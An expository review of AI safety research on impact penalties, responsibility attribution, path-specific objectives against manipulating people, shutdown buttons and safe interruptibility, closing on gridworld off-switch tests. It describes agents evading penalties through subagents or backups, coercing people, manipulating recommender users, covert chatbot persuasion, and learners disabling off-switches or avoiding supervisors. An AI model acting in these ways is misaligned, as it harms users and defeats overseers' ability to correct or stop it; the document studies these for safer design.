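Leaving people's reactions out of the count turns the worst plan, controlling people, into the best one. Turner writes that an agent that can reach a person only through the outside world might threaten them with something terrible, while one that can also act on their body or brain could control them more directly. Threats would fail only against someone who was indifferent between all outcomes. Turner expected an agent with good goals to remain well behaved under this scheme, but designers want an impact penalty mainly as protection against agents whose goals are wrong.

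Turner concluded that impact penalties lie on a continuum. At one end, the agent is held responsible for everything and gains by taking away people's freedom to act. At the other, the designers in effect assume that nobody can corrupt the people around the agent. Turner thought an additional penalty for killing people would not help much, because it would be hard to make robust and the agent could still coerce people in other ways.

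According to Krakovna, the inaction baseline encourages offsetting but discourages manipulation, because it counts what manipulated people do. The stepwise comparison does the reverse. Krakovna wondered whether some combination of the two could avoid encouraging either behavior, but did not propose one.

The scheme can't distinguish between two cases. In one, the machine forces a person to break a vase ("M makes H break a vase at gunpoint"). In the other, the machine does something and a person decides to break a vase for reasons of their own. The person does the breaking in both cases, so it cancels out in the comparison. Turner asked how to tell the cases apart without relying on values, and had no answer. A court would have little trouble, since a threat stops the threatened person's act from breaking the chain of causation, but judges are willing to say which kinds of pressure are wrong.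 Turner became more pessimistic about finding a short solution that avoids such judgements. Krakovna later expressed a similar view of impact measures in general to Filan, and credited the point to another researcher, Rohin Shah.

### Machines as scapegoats

Turner's next method, attainable utility preservation, seemed to solve the problem. It penalizes changes in what the agent could achieve without assigning responsibility for them, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by shifting blame. Turner argued that an agent would therefore incur about the same penalty for building a powerful successor as for becoming that successor.

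Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a gridworld in which a robot, A, avoids an impact penalty by building a second robot, or subagent. A earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty measures how far A's actions change its ability to get a robot onto a red button. A assembles the subagent from parts lying nearby and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then do whatever A would want. A attaches its own legs only after this. At every stage, A's quickest way of reaching the red button is still to walk there, so its measured ability never changes. A then stands still, which always carries zero penalty under the stepwise baseline, whatever the subagent is doing.

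Simulating further ahead doesn't necessarily help. A can program the subagent to keep A's ability at its old level for as long as A behaves as it does in the simulation, and to act freely once A does anything else. This trick fails if A does nothing in the simulation, because A is also doing nothing in reality and the subagent can't tell the simulation from reality. The penalty then works much like one with an inaction baseline.

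An inaction baseline is harder to evade, but Armstrong found a way around that too. In one layout, A starts eight squares from the red button and is penalized if its ability to reach the button increases. A must therefore take a long, winding corridor to the blue button. The subagent can take a short one that passes by the red button, because the formula tracks only A's abilities. This works only if A gives up some control over the subagent. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south!", A could have the red button pressed in one move, and its measured ability would jump. The subagent must still avoid stepping on the red button, which would bring the penalty back, so the rule against being able to press the button has in effect weakened into a rule against pressing it.

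A penalty on lost abilities is harder to evade with a subagent. If A must give its own legs to the subagent, A can no longer walk to the red button and is penalized for the loss, unless the subagent remains ready to obey. Armstrong's summary, *Subagents and impact measures*, concludes that subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty would otherwise allow, but not weaker.

The obvious repair is to add the subagent's abilities to A's, but the designers must then define a subagent. Armstrong asks how it would differ from a boulder that A has set rolling towards the blue button. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, and the same is true of a brainless robot built to go straight ahead. A neighbour whom the agent has talked into helping could also serve as the subagent. The neighbour can already walk, and someone who won't take further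 orders adds little to what the agent itself can do.

Turner replied by penalizing the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own task. If A builds a subagent that pursues that task, A can get more of its reward by standing still, so it incurs a penalty for building the subagent. Turner expected this to rule out tricks like Armstrong's. The change also penalizes an agent for acquiring a helper even when the help is harmless.

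A different problem arises when a backup AI is ready to take over, because this makes the first AI's impact look close to zero. An agent could create this situation by building a backup in one round of work, which would add little to its measured impact if the pair carried out the steps it would have taken alone. In the next round, each AI's impact would look close to zero because the other was ready to take over.

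Turner's scheme handles this case better than the inaction baseline, provided that the second AI is on the list of agents. The imagined backup behaves as though it had seen the first AI working, so it doesn't step in. In the comparison, half of the job goes undone, and each AI is penalized for its half. But if both AIs do the same damage at the same moment, and either could have caused it alone, taking away one AI's move changes nothing, so the scheme penalizes neither.

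### Dividing an effect between agents

The same thing can happen on a pavement. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, simulate a robot crossing the path of some pedestrians. On each turn everyone can stay put or move one to four steps in any of four directions, which makes 17 possible moves, some of which other people's movements block. The robot and one pedestrian block the same two moves for a second pedestrian. If either had stayed put, those moves would still have been blocked, so a measure that considers one agent at a time gives both a score of zero. George and colleagues therefore measure the responsibility of a group G for restricting a person j as

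(moves open to j if G had stayed put − moves actually open to j) / moves open to j if G had stayed put

For the robot and the pedestrian together, this is above zero. It doesn't say how much each of them should answer for, however.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a standard way of dividing a joint result among participants. Each participant's share is the difference it makes to the result when it joins, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. Turner guessed that a better version of the 2018 scheme, if there was one, might use something like the Shapley value or limit what the imagined agents know at each turn.

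Suppose a robot moves a vase into a neighbour's reach, which counts as 2 units of impact, and the neighbour then breaks it, which adds 8. The robot alone would cause 2 units, and the neighbour alone would cause none because the vase would be out of reach. Together they cause 10.

| Order of joining | Robot adds | Neighbour adds |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, then neighbour | 2 | 8 |
| Neighbour, then robot | 10 | 0 |
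| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 4 |

The inaction baseline would charge the robot 10, Turner's scheme would charge it 2, and the Shapley value charges it 6. The Shapley value also handles the case of the backup AI. If either AI alone would do all 10 units of damage, it charges each of them 5.

Dividing responsibility this way does not settle the gunpoint question. The vase breaks only if the robot makes the threat and the owner complies, so each is responsible for 4 of the 8 units of damage. The shares are the same if the robot merely mentions that the vase is in the way and an owner who never liked it cheerfully smashes it, because the damage still requires both of them. An agent can also reduce its share by involving more people. If a plan that does 8 units of damage cannot work without the robot and each of seven neighbours, the robot is responsible for only 1 unit.

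### Measuring how much passes through people

Researchers have since worked out how to measure the part of an effect that comes about through other agents' actions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI that suggests treatments for a hospital patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override them. If the patient does badly, a different suggestion might have helped, but perhaps only because the clinician would have overridden it, not because the suggested treatment was better. An investigator who looked only at the total effect would then misjudge the AI.

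Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, split the total into a part that travels through later agents' actions and a part that travels through changes in the state of the world. In their main example, the clinician follows the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment eventually fails. Had the clinician overridden it and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. The calculation compares three versions of events:

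1. What actually happened, where the chance of success is 0 because the treatment failed.
2. The clinician overrides the AI at step 10, and everything afterwards follows from that. The chance of success is about 0.82.
3. The clinician follows the AI at step 10 as before, but from then on both of them do what they would have done in version 2. The chance of success is about 0.374.

Going from version 1 to version 3 changes only the later decisions, so 0.374, or 45.6% of the total, passes through agents. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, is the difference between versions 3 and 2, and comes from the drug's influence on the patient's state. In the paper's terms,

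total effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

The second term is the change from version 2 back to version 3, which is negative here, so subtracting it adds 0.446. The word "reverse" matters because effects measured by holding everyone's later decisions at what they really were, and letting only the patient's state change, may not add up to the total. In one of the paper's experiments, they didn't.

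This division handles chains that alternate between choices and mechanical steps, but it has to assign each chain to one part. Suppose the drug changes the patient's blood pressure and the clinician responds with a second drug, which then acts on the patient's body. The result of the second drug belongs to the agents' part, even though two of the three links in the chain are physiological.

The paper then divides the agents' part between the clinician and the AI by Shapley value. The mathematical justification is a 1985 theorem by H. Peyton Young, under which the Shapley value is the only division where the shares add up to the whole, agents who contribute nothing get nothing, equal contributors get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on its own contributions and never falls when they grow. To test the method, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated 600 failed treatments and found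 8,728 single decisions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. When they measured the effects through the clinician and through the AI separately, the sum differed from the joint effect by as much as 95%, while the Shapley shares always added up to it. As they made the simulated clinician more trusting, and so less likely to override the AI, the clinician's share fell, reaching zero when trust was complete.

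The paper suggests using the results to assign blame. A clinician who has never worked with a particular version of the AI can't be expected to foresee how it will respond. In the main example, 26.5% of the effect passes through the AI's later recommendations and 19.1% through the clinician's own later choices. If the AI's share is left out, the clinician answers for 73.5% of the effect instead of all of it. The two shares add up to 45.6%, but this total doesn't measure human response because the method treats both the AI and the clinician as agents. Even the 19.1% isn't somebody else's reaction, since the clinician also made the original decision.

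### What the split needs, and what it leaves open

Calculating these shares requires a causal model that specifies what would have happened in this case if one decision had been different. Records of past cases aren't enough to determine that model, because several models can fit the same records and disagree about this case. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between them by assuming that chance influences are independent, and that each pushes its variable consistently in one direction along some ordering of its values. They had no true causal model of sepsis to check their choice of ordering against, so they repeated the experiment with five other orderings and reached similar conclusions. They acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice.

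The amount of computation also grows, because each imagined sequence of events requires simulating every agent's decisions. In another of their experiments, one agent was a language model, and running it took up more than 90% of the time. The number of effects needed for an exact Shapley value grows exponentially with the number of agents, although approximations need much less computation. The calculation is manageable for two agents at a bedside, but far more people react to a pink car on a busy street.

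The method also needs a list of agents, and the shares depend on who is on it. Suppose a nurse notices that the patient looks worse and turns up the oxygen. If the designers listed the nurse, the resulting improvement counts as passing through an agent. Otherwise it counts as a change in the patient's state, alongside the effects of the drugs. How an AI might draw up such a list for itself is a separate problem.

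Splitting the effect correctly doesn't settle whether to exempt the part that passes through the agents' responses, as the experiment with the language model shows. The model is a planner that instructs two simulated actors to fetch coloured objects and deliver them. In one version, the experimenters make an actor pick up a green object when the planner had asked for a pink one. Some of the effect on the total reward passes through the actor's later moves and some through the state of the world. In another version, they change the planner's instruction so that it asks that actor for the green object. The total effect is the same, but all of it now passes through the actor's response, because the planner can't touch anything itself.

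In the first version, the effect comes about only through the actions of the actor who picked up the wrong object. A penalty that exempted effects produced through other agents would therefore count the whole change against that actor and none of it against the planner. An AI that works by sending messages to people is in the planner's position. Nearly everything it brings about depends on somebody reading a message and deciding what to do, whether the message is an honest answer or a threat.

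## Can an agent affect people without using their reactions as a means?

Once people's acts no longer counted towards its impact, the robot's best plan was to threaten the vase's owner. The frightened owner would clear the corridor, and the robot would earn its 10 points. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) removes this incentive by having the agent score each action as if the action had not changed people's behaviour. An unthreatened owner would leave the vase where it is, so the threat earns nothing, while carrying the vase to the cupboard still earns 9. The robot therefore carries the vase, and its designers don't have to define what counts as a threat.

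Farquhar and colleagues call this a path-specific objective because it counts only the agent's effects along causal paths the designers have chosen.

### Delicate states

The method first divides the world into parts that designers can write a goal for and parts they should leave alone. The designers of a recommendation service can put a price on the bandwidth it uses, for example, but it is hard to specify which tastes its users ought to have. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. They suggest a person's political beliefs as an example.

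A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no ethical ranking of its values, or there may be one that designers can't describe. Sometimes designers could write the right reward but not enforce it. For example, if the state includes the program that computes the reward, an agent that rewrites the program can also delete the punishment for rewriting it. The law may forbid the reward, as it would a reward for deliberately moving a market price. Designers may also want a division of labour, such as the one in which a judge applies the law as it stands and ignores the politics.

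Leaving a delicate state out of the reward does not protect it. A recommender that earns a point per click has no explicit goal for its users' tastes, but it can still earn more points by changing them, because tastes affect clicks.

Taking away that gain makes people safe only if influence without a motive is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability, and compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press in the right places but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. In their computer security example, making users type out a deletion command in full prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, whereas a secret password protects against both. Path-specific objectives are suited to things that can withstand accidents but not attacks.

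### Finding the agent's means

A causal influence diagram can show what an agent has reason to influence. It is a graph of decisions, chance events and goals, with arrows showing what influences what. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results. Illness affects attendance too, but the decision doesn't affect who falls ill. The reviews of a recent paper, which the lecturer has also read, don't affect the results. So the lecturer has a reason to control attendance, but not illness or the reviews.

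The general test is that an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable X only if the diagram contains a directed path

decision → X → goal

Under an older definition, an agent had an incentive to influence X whenever it would gain from being able to set X at will. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would then have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if no move could bring this about.

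Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain what the test means by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the copy that works through X would change the agent's score, then X is one of its means. In the notation of *Agent Incentives* (2021), the incentive exists if, for every best policy, there is some situation and some alternative action a for which

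E[U_{X_a} | what the agent knows] ≠ E[U | what the agent knows]

U is the score, and U_{X_a} is the score when X has the value it would have had if the agent had taken action a, while the agent actually takes a different action. The graph can rule out an incentive, but a path through X shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it would be.

### Scoring with people held at a default

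An ordinary agent values an action a at E[U(a, Z_a)], where Z_a is the delicate state as that action would leave it. The path-specific agent uses

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where ā is a default action. The agent's action still affects people in reality, but the score ignores that effect. In tasks with many steps, Farquhar and colleagues also cut the arrows that run from the rest of the world into the delicate state. Otherwise the agent could reach a person's mood by rearranging the furniture.

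A commenter on Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example simple enough to calculate. A website suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one that doesn't appeal. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on a cat post and a 40% chance of clicking on a panda post. But reading one panda post changes the user's opinion of pandas, and the user then clicks on every later one.

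| Plan | Expected clicks in reality | Expected clicks if opinions stayed as they were |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An agent that maximizes real clicks shows pandas, whereas one that scores its plans with the user's original opinions shows cats, because it gets no credit for changing those opinions.

In Farquhar and colleagues' own example, an ice cream is melting at the far end of a path. The agent can take a long route or a short one that a person is blocking, and it can push the person into the river. The person's position is the delicate state.

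| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Earns 1 and ends | Earns 1 and ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Earns 10 and ends |
| Barge | Person goes into the river; earns 0 | Nothing happens |

The ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent assumes that the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, which makes the short way worthless, so it takes the long way and earns 1. A designer who had foreseen barging might have subtracted 11 points for it. The ordinary agent would then score −1, and the path-specific agent would still score 1.

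If the person is already in the river, the path-specific agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a one-in-ten chance of moving at random at each step. It occasionally knocked the person in by accident and then took the short path. Its average score after penalties was 0.9. They think an agent should usually respond to circumstances like this, as long as it doesn't create them on purpose.

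However, the path-specific agent is also indifferent to helping. Suppose the designers added a rescue action and a reward of 50 points for getting the person back onto the path. The agent would score the rescue as though the person were still in the water afterwards, so the rescue would not raise its score, and it would go for the ice cream instead.

### Ignoring a button

The idea goes back to Jessica Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), which credits it to Chris Olah. Taylor imagines an AI that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. It earns a point per paperclip if nobody presses the button, and points for shutting down if somebody does.

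| Action | Points if the button is not pressed | Points if it is pressed | What happens to the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | Not pressed |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | Pressed |
| Make 10 paperclips | 10 | 0 | Pressed |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 | Not pressed |

An ordinary agent destroys the button, which earns it 9 points. Taylor's agent must choose as though its choice had no effect on the button. Let d be the agent's policy, which may involve chance, and d′ any alternative to it. The value of the alternative is

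v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with B drawn from P(B | do(A)) and C from P(C | do(A′), do(B))

Here A is an action drawn from d, A′ is one drawn from d′, B is the state of the button and C is the outcome. So the agent's real policy determines the button, while the alternative policy determines everything else. A policy is acceptable if no alternative has a higher value.

No single action is acceptable. If the agent always makes 10 paperclips, the button is always pressed, in which case it would do better to shut down. If it always shuts down, the button is never pressed, and it would do better to make paperclips. The only acceptable policy is to do each half the time. The agent then calculates an expected score of 5 points, but it actually scores 0 every time, because the button is pressed whenever it makes paperclips and never pressed when it shuts down.

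Farquhar and colleagues avoid this circle by fixing a default that does not depend on the policy they are training. If the default is to shut down at once, the button counts as unpressed. Making 10 paperclips then scores 10 points and destroying the button scores 9, so the agent makes its paperclips and lets people switch it off.

A commenter on Taylor's proposal found another difficulty. Suppose somebody tosses a coin in front of the agent and will press the button only if it lands heads. The agent should make paperclips if the person will press the button and staples otherwise, and paperclips are worth slightly more. Taylor's agent makes paperclips even after seeing tails, because the button press in its calculation depends on a fresh toss. It would likewise ignore signs that people were about to shut it down. The commenter wanted it to treat those signs as a hint that its goal was wrong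 and limit the damage. In Farquhar and colleagues' version, the agent forecasts the delicate state from the present situation, so it could use the result of the toss it has seen.

### No reason to influence, or a reason not to

Penalizing an agent for changing people's preferences would again lead to interference. Ward, Everitt and colleagues warn in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that a recommender with such a penalty may try to stop its users from developing new interests. A music service might stop recommending jazz as soon as a listener began to enjoy it. A path-specific agent has no reason to suppress the listener's new interest or to encourage it. Ward and colleagues describe the penalized agent as trying not to influence people, and the path-specific agent as not trying to influence them.

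The drawback is that an agent with no motive to influence people won't correct the influence it has unintentionally. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that path-specific objectives do not help with echo chambers, in which a recommender and its user narrow each other's range without either intending to. Adding an impact penalty might help, but it would also restore some of the agent's incentive to keep people from changing.

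Designers can also shorten the agent's horizon. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval. The paper uses the same graphical test to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or later rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. But the overseer's approval still lies on a path from the action to the reward, so the agent still has an incentive to influence that one human response.

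### Drift without a motive

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender built by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A neural network chooses an article for each user and earns a point for each click. Users who click become more loyal and come back more often, and by assumption users grow more interested in whatever the network shows them. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replace the worst. This selection favours networks that happen to make their users' tastes more predictable.

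Farquhar and colleagues treated tastes as delicate but not loyalty, on the grounds that a service may earn loyalty by being good. When choosing which networks to copy, they scored each one as if tastes had followed a default, and they compared three defaults:

- tastes stay exactly as they were at the start;
- each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step;
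- tastes change as they would if a network picked articles at random.

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three slowed the drift in tastes by similar amounts, with the random-picking default doing slightly better than the others. The networks predicted clicks about as accurately as before, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy was to move the networks to different users at every step, so that they would gain less from users they had influenced. At first tastes drifted less, but only because the networks learned more slowly. Later the networks became more accurate, and tastes drifted further.

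But tastes still drifted under the path-specific objective, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. An accurate network shows people more of what they already like, and in this simulation that alone makes them like it more. Farquhar and colleagues describe the simulated environment as unstable, and conclude that removing a control incentive is not enough to ensure safety, though it does reduce the harm. In a more worrying example they give, the article a user would find most interesting, given their present views, would also radicalize them. A recommender would do the same damage whether it was optimized only to interest this user or to radicalize them.

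They also point out that stability is hard to prove. One bad outcome from ordinary behaviour refutes it, but no number of good outcomes proves it for every agent that might appear.

### Filling in the default

The scores depend on the default, and a poor default can make the agent plan badly. Suppose a car-painting robot starts at six in the morning, when the owner is asleep, and its designers fix the owner's state at its starting value. The robot will then plan as if the owner will stay asleep all day, and may take the wheels off a car that the owner needs at nine. Farquhar and colleagues recommend fixing the state only where they expect little change. They prefer to simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, but this requires an accurate model of the people involved.

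Experiments can supply the missing numbers only for effects that take a single step. Suppose a delivery robot's route today determines both where it will be tomorrow and what the residents think of it. To score the route, the designers need tomorrow's deliveries to depend on the robot's real position and the residents' opinions to depend on its default position, but no trial can put the robot in both places at once. A simulator can run both versions with the same chance events and combine the results. Without a simulator, designers must rely on assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their approximations will sometimes be inaccurate, but note that each still removes the incentive to influence the delicate state, because none lets the agent's action affect the forecast of that state.

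Armstrong and Gorman show how an agent can keep manipulating people after its designers have removed its incentive to do so. In their example, an agent matches players in a mobile game that makes money when they buy weapons. It can match a beginner with a stronger opponent who carries either a plain longsword or a flashy, expensive mace that is no better. A beginner who loses to the longsword still rates the two weapons equally and buys the longsword because it is cheaper. One who loses to the mace comes to overrate it and pays the higher price. To remove the incentive to manipulate, the designers tell the agent to predict purchases as if the beginner's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

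However, watching the mace also teaches the beginner how to use one. Everyone in the agent's data who learned about maces also came to overrate them, so the agent has never seen one change without the other. It could conclude that the ranking drives purchases, in which case the instruction works. But it could just as well conclude that knowing how to use a mace drives them, in which case resetting the ranking changes nothing and the agent keeps choosing opponents with maces. More data might include a rare player who learned about the mace without overrating it, but that player could be an artist who bought it for its looks, and the agent would then assume that everyone behaves like that artist.

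Replying to the post, Everitt agreed that an agent without a control incentive may still influence something as a side effect. The researchers had added "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the problem was worse than side effects, since the agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. The example shows that designers may remove the correct arrow from their diagram and still leave the same influence in place. It doesn't refute the graphical test, which concerns what the agent gains in a given model.

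### Choosing what is delicate

If the designers treat everything people decide as delicate, the robot in the corridor gets no credit for threatening the vase's owner or for asking politely, because it scores its words as though the owner had never heard them. An assistant that acts only by sending messages would then have almost no outcomes to pursue.

Designers must therefore choose which human responses the agent may use. In the recommender simulation, loyalty is as much a human response as taste, and an agent free to build loyalty could do so by flattery as well as by good service. Things other than people can also be delicate, such as a market price or the code that computes a reward. So the designers must draw the line between human responses and mechanical consequences themselves before the method can apply it, and Farquhar and colleagues describe drawing it as a complicated ethical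 decision. The designers also have to decide how to divide the world into variables and find a way to observe the ones they want to protect, which is hard when those are beliefs.

Their framework covers several earlier proposals as special cases, including decoupled approval and counterfactual reward, which protect the process that produces an agent's reward.

### Are political beliefs stable?

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are already exposed to influences from many directions. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to this claim.

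Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) give strong evidence in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that political beliefs can be manipulated. They had people in Britain discuss policy questions by text with either an AI or a human trying to change their minds. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters moved them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after coaching that let them practise against the AI. Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it.

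Five to ten months later, among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

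Part of the difference arose because 40% of the people with the secretly persuasive chatbot never saw it mention basic income. After adjusting for this, Velez and colleagues still estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations on people who did receive the arguments. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while people had days or weeks to forget the covert remarks. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to raise basic income within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the arguments was 0.14 standard deviations.

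These results give the stability claim some indirect support. If a chatbot that tries to persuade people with scattered remarks has so little effect, one that makes similar remarks by accident should not have more. Velez and colleagues also chose an issue on which they expected opinions to change easily.

The evidence on long conversations is less reassuring. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A detailed but one-sided answer to a sincere question could contain just as many claims even if the model isn't trying to persuade. If a model leans the same way with all its users, the shifts in their views will not cancel out. Velez and colleagues note that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

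Both studies measured the effects of chatbots instructed to persuade, so neither measured unmotivated influence directly. Velez and colleagues' control group also used a chatbot, so comparing the groups would not reveal any drift that ordinary use causes in everyone. To measure that drift, researchers would have to compare people who use an ordinary assistant with people who use none.

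## Can a learner ignore human overrides yet heed physical damage?

Path-specific objectives change how an agent scores its plans so that it has no reason to steer people. Some learning algorithms ignore one kind of human response, the override, without any change to the scoring. Unfortunately, they also ignore damage to the agent itself.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem of overrides with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying boxes in earns a higher reward because it is more important. But it rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it learns to stay inside, even though the person intervened to keep it dry and not because the outside boxes mattered less.

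Armstrong had earlier proposed compensating an agent for the reward it loses through an interruption, an idea related to utility indifference. In the 2016 paper, the interruption instead changes the agent's own behaviour for a while, as if the agent had decided to stop. If h is everything that has happened so far, the agent's behaviour becomes

INT(π)(a | h) = θ_t · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t · I(h)) · π(a | h)

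Here π is the agent's ordinary policy and π_INT is what it does when interrupted, such as standing still. I(h) indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ_t is the chance that the interruption takes effect at time t. An agent is safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, its ordinary policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) classes this as part of corrigibility.

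The chance θ_t has to start below 1, or the agent might never find out what happens when nobody stops it. It then rises towards 1, but *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that the method works only if it rises slowly enough. Under one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, θ_t = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), a stop button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps, although the operator could press it again.

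"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, is safely interruptible. The closely related algorithm Sarsa is not, but a small change makes it so. The paper also proves a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent that learns to act well in every deterministic world a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run such an agent.

### When the agent does something other than what it chose

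Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this work from interruptions to any change between an agent's choice and what it does. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of trial-and-error learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P_S(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a), and a discount γ that makes later rewards count for less. Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds one more function:

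P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π

When the agent's actions are not modified, it has a single policy, π(a | s). Otherwise it has two policies, a virtual one that it chooses and an empirical one that it carries out.

The added function can represent a supervisor who takes the controls, a filter that blocks dangerous moves, or a worn motor. The model does not record whether a person was involved.

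### Where the learners differ

Three of the four algorithms that Langlois and Everitt compared keep a table of values Q(s, a). Each entry estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent carries out action a in state s. After every step, the algorithm moves the entry for the action it has just carried out towards a target:

target = reward + γ · (value of the next step)

The algorithms differ in how they value the next step.

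- Q-learning uses the highest entry for the next state, whatever the agent does there.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the entry for the action that the agent's own policy picks, even if a supervisor then overrides it. Orseau and Armstrong's safe version of Sarsa does the same.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the entry for the action that the agent really carries out next.

The fourth kind of algorithm, evolution strategies, keeps no table. It tries many slightly different policies and moves towards those with the highest total reward.

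This example adapts numbers from one of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs. A robot paints cars in a garage or in the street, with a discount factor γ of 0.5. In the garage, it can paint the car at the back for 0.9 points and stay inside, or paint the car in the doorway for 1 point and end up in the street. In the street, it can keep painting for 1 point a step or go back inside for 0 points. It rains on half of the steps in the street, and when it rains, a supervisor makes the robot go inside.

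With no supervisor, painting in the street is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and going in is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Suppose the table already contains these values. The robot paints the car in the doorway, and it starts to rain. The robot chooses to keep painting, but the supervisor sends it in.

| Learner | Value of the next step | Target for the doorway car |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 (the best entry) | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
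| Virtual Sarsa | 2 (painting, which the robot chose) | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 1 (going in, which the robot did) | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |

In dry weather, all three targets are 2. Empirical Sarsa's targets therefore average 1.75, which is less than the 1.9 for the car at the back, and the robot begins to stay inside. Because the entries are updated from one another, they settle at 1.63 for the doorway and 1.80 for the back. Under Q-learning and virtual Sarsa they stay at 2 and 1.9, so the robot keeps going out. A robot that always goes out scores an average of 1.60 discounted points, less than the 1.80 it would get by staying in. Evolution strategies compare only these totals, so they would keep the robot inside, as empirical Sarsa does.

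The supervisor's order doesn't lower the entry for painting in the street either. The robot went in, so the reward of zero counts towards the entry for going in. Overrides change how often Q-learning and virtual Sarsa update each entry, but not the value each entry approaches. Langlois and Everitt prove that both algorithms end up with the values of a world without modifications, as long as the agent keeps carrying out every action in every state.

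Empirical Sarsa has no such guarantee, because there may be no stable policy for it to converge to. In one example, the modification happens only if the agent is certain to choose a particular action. That action looks best until the agent is certain to choose it, and then the modification makes it look bad.

The algorithms also differ in how they might evade a supervisor. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides, so it can favour disabling an off-switch in advance or avoiding places where supervisors step in. But it compares its present options as if the one it picks will be carried out, so it has no incentive to disguise the present choice. Evolution strategies can favour disguise as well, because they favour any behaviour that raises the total reward.

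### The off-switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on two gridworlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017). In Off-Switch, a robot loses 1 point per step on its way to a goal worth 50. Its route passes through a narrow corridor where, half the time, it stops for the rest of the episode. This represents somebody switching it off to protect other warehouse workers. An episode can last 100 steps, so a robot stopped there ends with −100 points. It can prevent this by taking a longer route over a button that disables the switch.

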